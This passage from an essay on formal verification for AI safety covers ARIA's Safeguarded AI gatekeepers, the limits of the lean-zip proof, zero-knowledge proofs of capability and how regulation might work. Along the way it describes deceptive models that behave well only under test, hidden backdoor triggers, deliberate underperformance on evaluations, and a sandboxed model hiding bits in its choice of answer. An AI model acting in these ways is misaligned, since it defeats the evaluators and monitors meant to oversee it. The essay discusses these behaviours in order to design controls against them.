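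The main argument for requiring certificates is that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker can also give a network a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. A deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Even without deception, showing that failures are rare takes a lot of data. A car that fails on average once every million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails less often than that takes about three million miles without a failure, and the result holds only if the roads and other drivers stay the same.

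### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is a program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which started in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, who designed the program, wanted to show that frontier AI could do useful work in areas such as power grids while a "gatekeeper" allowed only actions with a safety guarantee. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

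Faster progress in AI led ARIA to change its plan. ARIA had intended to pay a team to train models for the gatekeeper system. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA canceled this because he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs, and canceled the next round of projects on physical systems. ARIA had originally assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but it now considers that assumption false.

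Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, revised the program's goals in May 2026. Ammann's new program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the program will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

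ARIA's web page lists few finished results so far. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to test its tools. This work does not yet show that a certificate can make a powerful AI system safe to use in the physical world.

There is better evidence that verified software can withstand attacks. Ammann's thesis cites an earlier American military program in which components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel held up under sustained attack by hired experts, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Few others followed this example because the proofs took so much labor, which ARIA hopes AI will greatly reduce. Dalrymple also wants developers to train AI systems on such tasks because a proof must cover every case and is harder to fake than a passed software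 test, although the kernel bugs of 2026 show that proofs can still be faked.

### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro largely agrees about transformers. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), he explains that the gatekeeper checks the network's proposals rather than the network itself. The network must submit a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper rejects any solution whose proof fails. The network's size then doesn't matter, but someone still has to specify what a safe solution is.

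Hatfield-Dodds also argues that someone must still show that a world model matches reality, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that a model can be safe without being exact. The greenhouse model only limits how much the weather can change the temperature, without predicting the weather itself. A monitor can watch for larger changes and switch to a backup controller when the model is wrong. This works well if the system can still reach a safe state after a minute of errors, but not if a single mistake is irreversible.

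Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to build accurate models too. But a safety proof must cover every plan the system might try. It may be possible to predict the effects of one plan, which is all an attacker needs, without being able to model all of them.

The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that predicting a virus's effects would require a molecular simulation of an entire body. Ammann responds that a cautious test needs much less. A virus must enter a cell to infect someone, so one could model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject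 any sequence that might allow entry. The test would block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond present abilities. The test also covers only infection, and DNA can do harm in other ways.

Omohundro answers the same objection differently. He says that he and Tegmark always meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to be responsible for deciding which sequences are safe. The board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. This guarantees much less than the 2023 paper's requirement that designs be "provably safe for humans", but engineers could achieve it because a computer can easily check whether a sequence is on a list.

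Guarantees may also hold only for short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees are still useful, because an operator can renew them or shut the system down when they expire. In the greenhouse, the operator could keep an ordinary thermostat as a backup. The verifier would then only have to show that the AI controller's next two steps leave the temperature within a range the thermostat can still correct. Each check covers only two minutes, but the greenhouse stays safe indefinitely as long as the world model is right.

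Ammann accepts that the method does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It suits areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains. One commenter, who was at the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, complains that advocates use such closed areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but use general AI to argue that they are necessary. The commenter calls the approach "vaporware". Others reply that this is unfair so soon after the first papers. But the mismatch remains, because Ammann wants the method to handle systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, which nobody has formally modeled.

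Finally, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people will settle for AI that only answers formal questions. Anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro proposes protecting chips, networks and laboratories so that an agent can do little damage. He admits that small models on phones may also become dangerous, and no rule for large data centers would stop those. ARIA's emphasis on cybersecurity fits this concern, because a verified firewall protects against an attacker whether or not the attacker's AI has a certificate.

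### Which claims have certificates

The proposals differ partly because "is this AI system dangerous?" covers several kinds of claim, and only some of them have certificates.

| Claim | Certificate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do X | A finished example of X | How much people helped, and how often the system succeeds |
| This program obeys this policy | A proof about the program's code | Unverified parts, hardware and whether the policy is the right one |
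| This model produced this response | A cryptographic proof of the computation | Whether the response is correct or safe |
| The system cannot or will not do X | None known for a general-purpose system | – |

Claims that an AI can do something are the easiest to certify. In September 2026, people using AI coding agents factored two RSA challenge numbers, and anyone can confirm the factors by multiplying them. In October, an Anthropic model worked out how the "seed" numbers in a US elliptic-curve standard had been generated, and an outsider confirmed this by reproducing the seeds.

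Some attacks on cryptography can be checked just as easily. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. A cryptography blog's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it forges signatures. The AES attack reduces the work needed, but still leaves too much for anyone to confirm it by running it to the end. A Lean proof can help, but an expert must check that the theorem describes the attack correctly.

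An assessor learns much less when a model fails than when it succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of 1,000. An assessor who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries 10,000 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. The assessor may also have used the wrong prompt or too few tools, or the model may have failed on purpose. A refusal is even weaker evidence, because someone with access to the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

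A certificate of inability would have to cover every tool, setting and prompt, and there are far too many prompts to try. The claim to be certified is also hard to state. For example, "the model never outputs the factors of this number" is false if a user who already knows the factors can put them in the prompt and get the model to repeat them. The assessor wants to know whether the model gives people abilities they would otherwise lack, which depends on the people as well as the model. Ammann's thesis proposes specifications of this kind, which limit the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Verifying one requires a world model that covers both cases.

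Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by proving a claim about the software around the model. For example, they may be able to prove that a sandbox never opens a network connection, whatever the program inside it does. This claim is about an ordinary program, so it can have a certificate even if nobody understands the model.

But a model could still do harm through the output that leaves the sandbox. If 1,024 different solutions to a task would all pass the gatekeeper, the model can hide ten bits of information in its choice among them, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. For "write 8051 as a product of two primes, smaller first", the model can only answer "83 × 97" or decline to answer, so its response carries at most one bit. Few useful tasks have a unique solution, and for tasks with several, Ammann suggests limiting how much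 information the choice can carry.

### What the lean-zip proof covered

Even a claim about an ordinary program covers less than people may expect. Ten AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of their main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns exactly the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent searched the code of lean-zip for faults. The theorems and documentation were removed first, and the agent didn't know that the code was verified. In about 19 hours it ran the program 105 million times on generated inputs, used several tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files based on known attacks. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is impressive because similar C libraries have had such errors for decades.

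The agent did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. This code used the size listed in an archive for its contents without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was the memory error in Lean's runtime. The runtime added 24 bytes to each memory request, so for a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes the sum overflowed and the runtime reserved only 23 bytes.

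The theorem also does not prove that lean-zip is a good compression library. A program that copied its input without compressing it would satisfy the same theorem. So would one that behaved badly on damaged files, since the theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker is more likely to send a damaged file than a correct one. A regulator who accepted the label "formally verified" without reading the theorem would have missed both the archive fault and the runtime error.

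A safety requirement for AI would face the same problem on a larger scale. A proof that a gatekeeper handles every well-formed proposal correctly does not cover malformed proposals, or routes from the model to the outside world that bypass the gatekeeper. Ammann's thesis notes that as AI systems take over the proofs, more of what people must trust lies in the specification and its assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people find gaps in both.

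### Proving a dangerous ability without showing how

Publishing an example is a bad way to prove an ability if others could use the example to cause harm. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. In July, Anthropic had openly described its attacks on HAWK and shortened AES because neither attack affected any system in use. The December statement contains no evidence that outsiders can check, so they must rely on the companies and the officials who saw the evidence.

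A zero-knowledge proof could offer more. It convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a prover wants to show that she knows a number whose square leaves the remainder 23 when divided by 77. Her secret is 10, since 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. The proof goes as follows:

1. The prover picks a random number, for example 6, and sends the remainder of its square, 36.
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
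3. If it lands heads, the prover reveals 6, and the verifier confirms that 6² = 36.
4. If it lands tails, the prover multiplies the random number by her secret and reveals 60. The verifier confirms that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder, 58.

Someone who could answer both heads and tails would know both 6 and 60, and could calculate the secret from them. A cheat can therefore prepare for only one result of the toss, and has a 50% chance of getting caught. After 20 rounds, each with a new random number, a cheat has less than a one in a million chance of succeeding. The verifier learns nothing about the secret, because each answer looks like a random number. The verifier could have made up similar records alone by choosing the results of the tosses first.

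Anyone can solve this small example by trying a few numbers, but for the product of two very large primes, finding such square roots is as hard as finding the primes. A company could therefore prove that it had broken a particular key without revealing the key's factors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, every claim with a short, checkable certificate also has a zero-knowledge proof, including the claim "I have a Lean proof of this theorem, and the kernel accepts it". A company could publish a theorem about how fast its attack runs and keep the proof secret, although experts would still have to check the theorem's wording.

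A simpler test than a zero-knowledge proof is often enough. If a company says it can break a certain kind of key, an assessor can generate a new one and ask the company to break it. A correct answer proves the ability without revealing the method. But the test reveals which kind of key is weak, and the December statement did not disclose even that. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could show that it can break at least one of ten listed systems without revealing which.

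A zero-knowledge proof may be unreliable when the claim concerns cryptography itself. Many of the shortest such proofs rely on elliptic curves, and a company that had found a weakness in those curves might be able to forge one. The assessor would therefore have to insist on a proof system with different foundations.

Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google made a major advance in quantum computing and used a zero-knowledge proof to keep the details secret and prevent misuse. Bischoff adds that the secrecy backfired. Withholding a method can delay attackers, but it also keeps other experts from finding mistakes or building on the work.

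The same kind of cryptography can connect a result to a particular AI model. A factored number shows that a company has some way to factor it, but not that a model did the work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. A response that normally takes ten seconds would take roughly 12 to 16 minutes, which is too slow for ordinary use but acceptable for an occasional test.

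Zero-knowledge proofs don't help with claims that a system cannot do something, because they hide a certificate and those claims have none.

### What a requirement would say

A law that required only a proof of safety would let developers choose an easy theorem, such as that a model's output never exceeds a million words. Proof-carrying code avoided this problem because the host set the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation, for instance as a maximum number of accidents of a given severity per year. ARIA has sought research on how people with conflicting interests could agree on such a figure. Stating the choice in a formal language makes it visible, but people must still decide who makes it.

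The specification would also have to name the whole system the proof covers. The lean-zip case suggests asking for a list of everything outside the proof, such as file readers, runtimes and hardware. A regulator would need to reject a proof about a sandbox if the company's model had another connection to the internet.

A public certificate is easy to check. The regulator and anyone else can run several independent checkers, as users of Lean now do. If the certificate contains secrets, a zero-knowledge proof or a trusted inspector has to replace public checking. Someone must also make sure that the system in use is the one the proof covers, which Ammann's thesis lists as an unsolved problem. FlashProve solves part of it for a model that answers over the internet, and Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A physical machine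 would still need inspections.

Current commitments are much looser. The Australian Government's *Second key update*, a summary of an international report on AI safety, reports that 12 companies published safety frameworks in 2025 and that outsiders find the commitments hard to verify. Some of these commitments could become checkable fairly soon. For example, a company might prove that its access-control software never releases model weights without two approvals, or that it ran a safety test on the same model it later sold.

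Requiring certificates for claims that a model has a dangerous ability would have a different weakness, because developers have little reason to look for an ability that would bring restrictions. The regulator would have to require developers to search for such abilities as well as certify what they find. A cryptographic record could show that a developer ran a set of tests on the right model, but not that the tests were good enough to find what the model can do.

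The hardest choice is what to do with a system that has no certificate. Tegmark and Omohundro would not let it run. Today that rule would ban every general-purpose chatbot, because none has a proof that it will not cause serious harm. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a quantitative bound in place of a proof, which would allow more systems but bring back the assumptions that make testing unreliable. A regulator could also restrict what an uncertified model is connected to.

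For a DNA synthesis machine, such a rule could be short. A biosafety board would publish a list of permitted sequences. The manufacturer would supply a proof that the control software lets the machine make only those sequences, and the regulator would check the proof and inspect the machine. Nobody could connect the machine to an AI system without an accepted proof. Nobody would have to prove what information about viruses the AI system contains, but the rule would not stop a person from taking the system's advice to an unregulated laboratory.
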